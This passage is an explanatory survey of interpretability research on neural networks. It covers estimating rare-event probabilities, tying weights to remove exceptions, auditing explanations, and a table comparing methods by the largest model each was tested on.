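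Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead changed the model's weights by training it to produce the rare event more often. They limited this training when the reweighted samples became unstable. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and on a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion weights. In the setting that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in ten million and 1 in a billion. On GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

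These impressive results don't solve the problem of detecting rare signals. If an exceptional neuron responds only to an unusual prompt, estimates for other prompts provide no information about it.

Researchers may also be able to estimate probabilities without running any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how each layer transforms the whole distribution of activations. In networks 256 neurons wide, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests.

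Their networks had random weights, however, and the method doesn't yet work well for trained ones. For partly trained networks, they suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. This split resembles an explanation with a template, a list of exceptions and a limit on the noise. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the broader aim of finding an algorithm that takes an explanation as input and estimates how the network will behave. Such an explanation would have to include the exceptions, but a person wouldn't necessarily have to understand it.

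### Removing exceptions by design

Developers can also prevent some exceptions by tying weights, which means storing one set of weights and deriving every member of a family from it. The residuals within the family are then exactly zero. Convolutional networks do this for positions in an image, and Olah and colleagues' network with built-in rotated copies did it for angles.

If training adds an unusual connection to a tied family, every member gets a copy. A researcher who studies the template will find the connection there. It will also be easier to trigger, because it responds at every angle.

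But an exception can still arise outside the tied neurons. In Olah and colleagues' network, only half the neurons came in rotated copies, so one could appear in the other half. Unless the next layer is tied too, it can also give one copy an unusually large outgoing weight, so that sixteen detectors that differ only in rotation have very different effects on the answer.

Tying weights also requires developers to know the symmetry before training, and most language-model neurons have no known symmetry. Barbiero and colleagues propose defining interpretability through symmetries, but Gauderis and colleagues note that such constraints are hard to apply to existing models, though they can guide the design of new ones. We could force an existing network to fit the symmetry by deleting its residuals, but that might delete useful corrections.

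### Making explanations easier to audit

Even a careful explanation can be wrong, so other researchers must be able to check it. Lan and colleagues cite the two conflicting explanations of the permutation networks as an example. They propose a shared platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. A tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and useful practices would gradually become guidelines.

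Their example guidelines include testing explanations on unfamiliar inputs, using random samples instead of hand-picked cases, reporting failures, and checking that a method gives worse results on a random network. These would catch many common mistakes, but a random sample can still miss a rare signal. An audit should therefore also report how many inputs the researchers tested and the worst error they found.

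A three-part explanation is easier to audit than a template alone because a single unlisted neuron whose leftover weights exceed ε would refute it. If researchers reported only the template's average fit, they could reply to such a counterexample that the template was never meant to cover every neuron.

The system Lan and colleagues describe is still a proposal. They warn against treating guidelines as a checklist, since passing it could create a false sense of rigour.

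### Which methods work on large models?

The methods that researchers have tried on the largest models provide the weakest guarantees:

| Method | Researchers | Largest networks tested | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare neurons with their earlier versions | Shone and Dunlap | Language models with about 460,000 neurons | Changes since the earlier version |
| Replace activations with simulated ones | Tigges and colleagues | A language model with 35 billion weights | The texts tested |
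| Estimate rare answers to a fixed prompt | Yang and colleagues | A language model with 2.6 billion weights | The chosen prompt |
| Estimate rare responses to random inputs | Parulekar and Liu | Language models with up to four layers | The chosen distribution of inputs |
| Merge neurons that respond alike | Ashok and colleagues | Digit readers with six layers of 1,000 neurons | The merging error on the chosen inputs |
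| Merge neurons and prove a rule | Elboher and colleagues | Aircraft networks with 300 hidden neurons | Every input in the specified range |

No published explanation of a large language model seems to combine a template, a list of exceptions and a proven limit on everything else. For now, researchers could combine the methods that need less computation. They could use weights to choose 10,000 suspicious neurons from a million, search for 100 inputs that widen the gap for each neuron, and run the replacement test only on those inputs. That would take a million replacement runs, plus the computation for the searches, instead of the 100 billion runs needed to test every neuron on 100,000 inputs.
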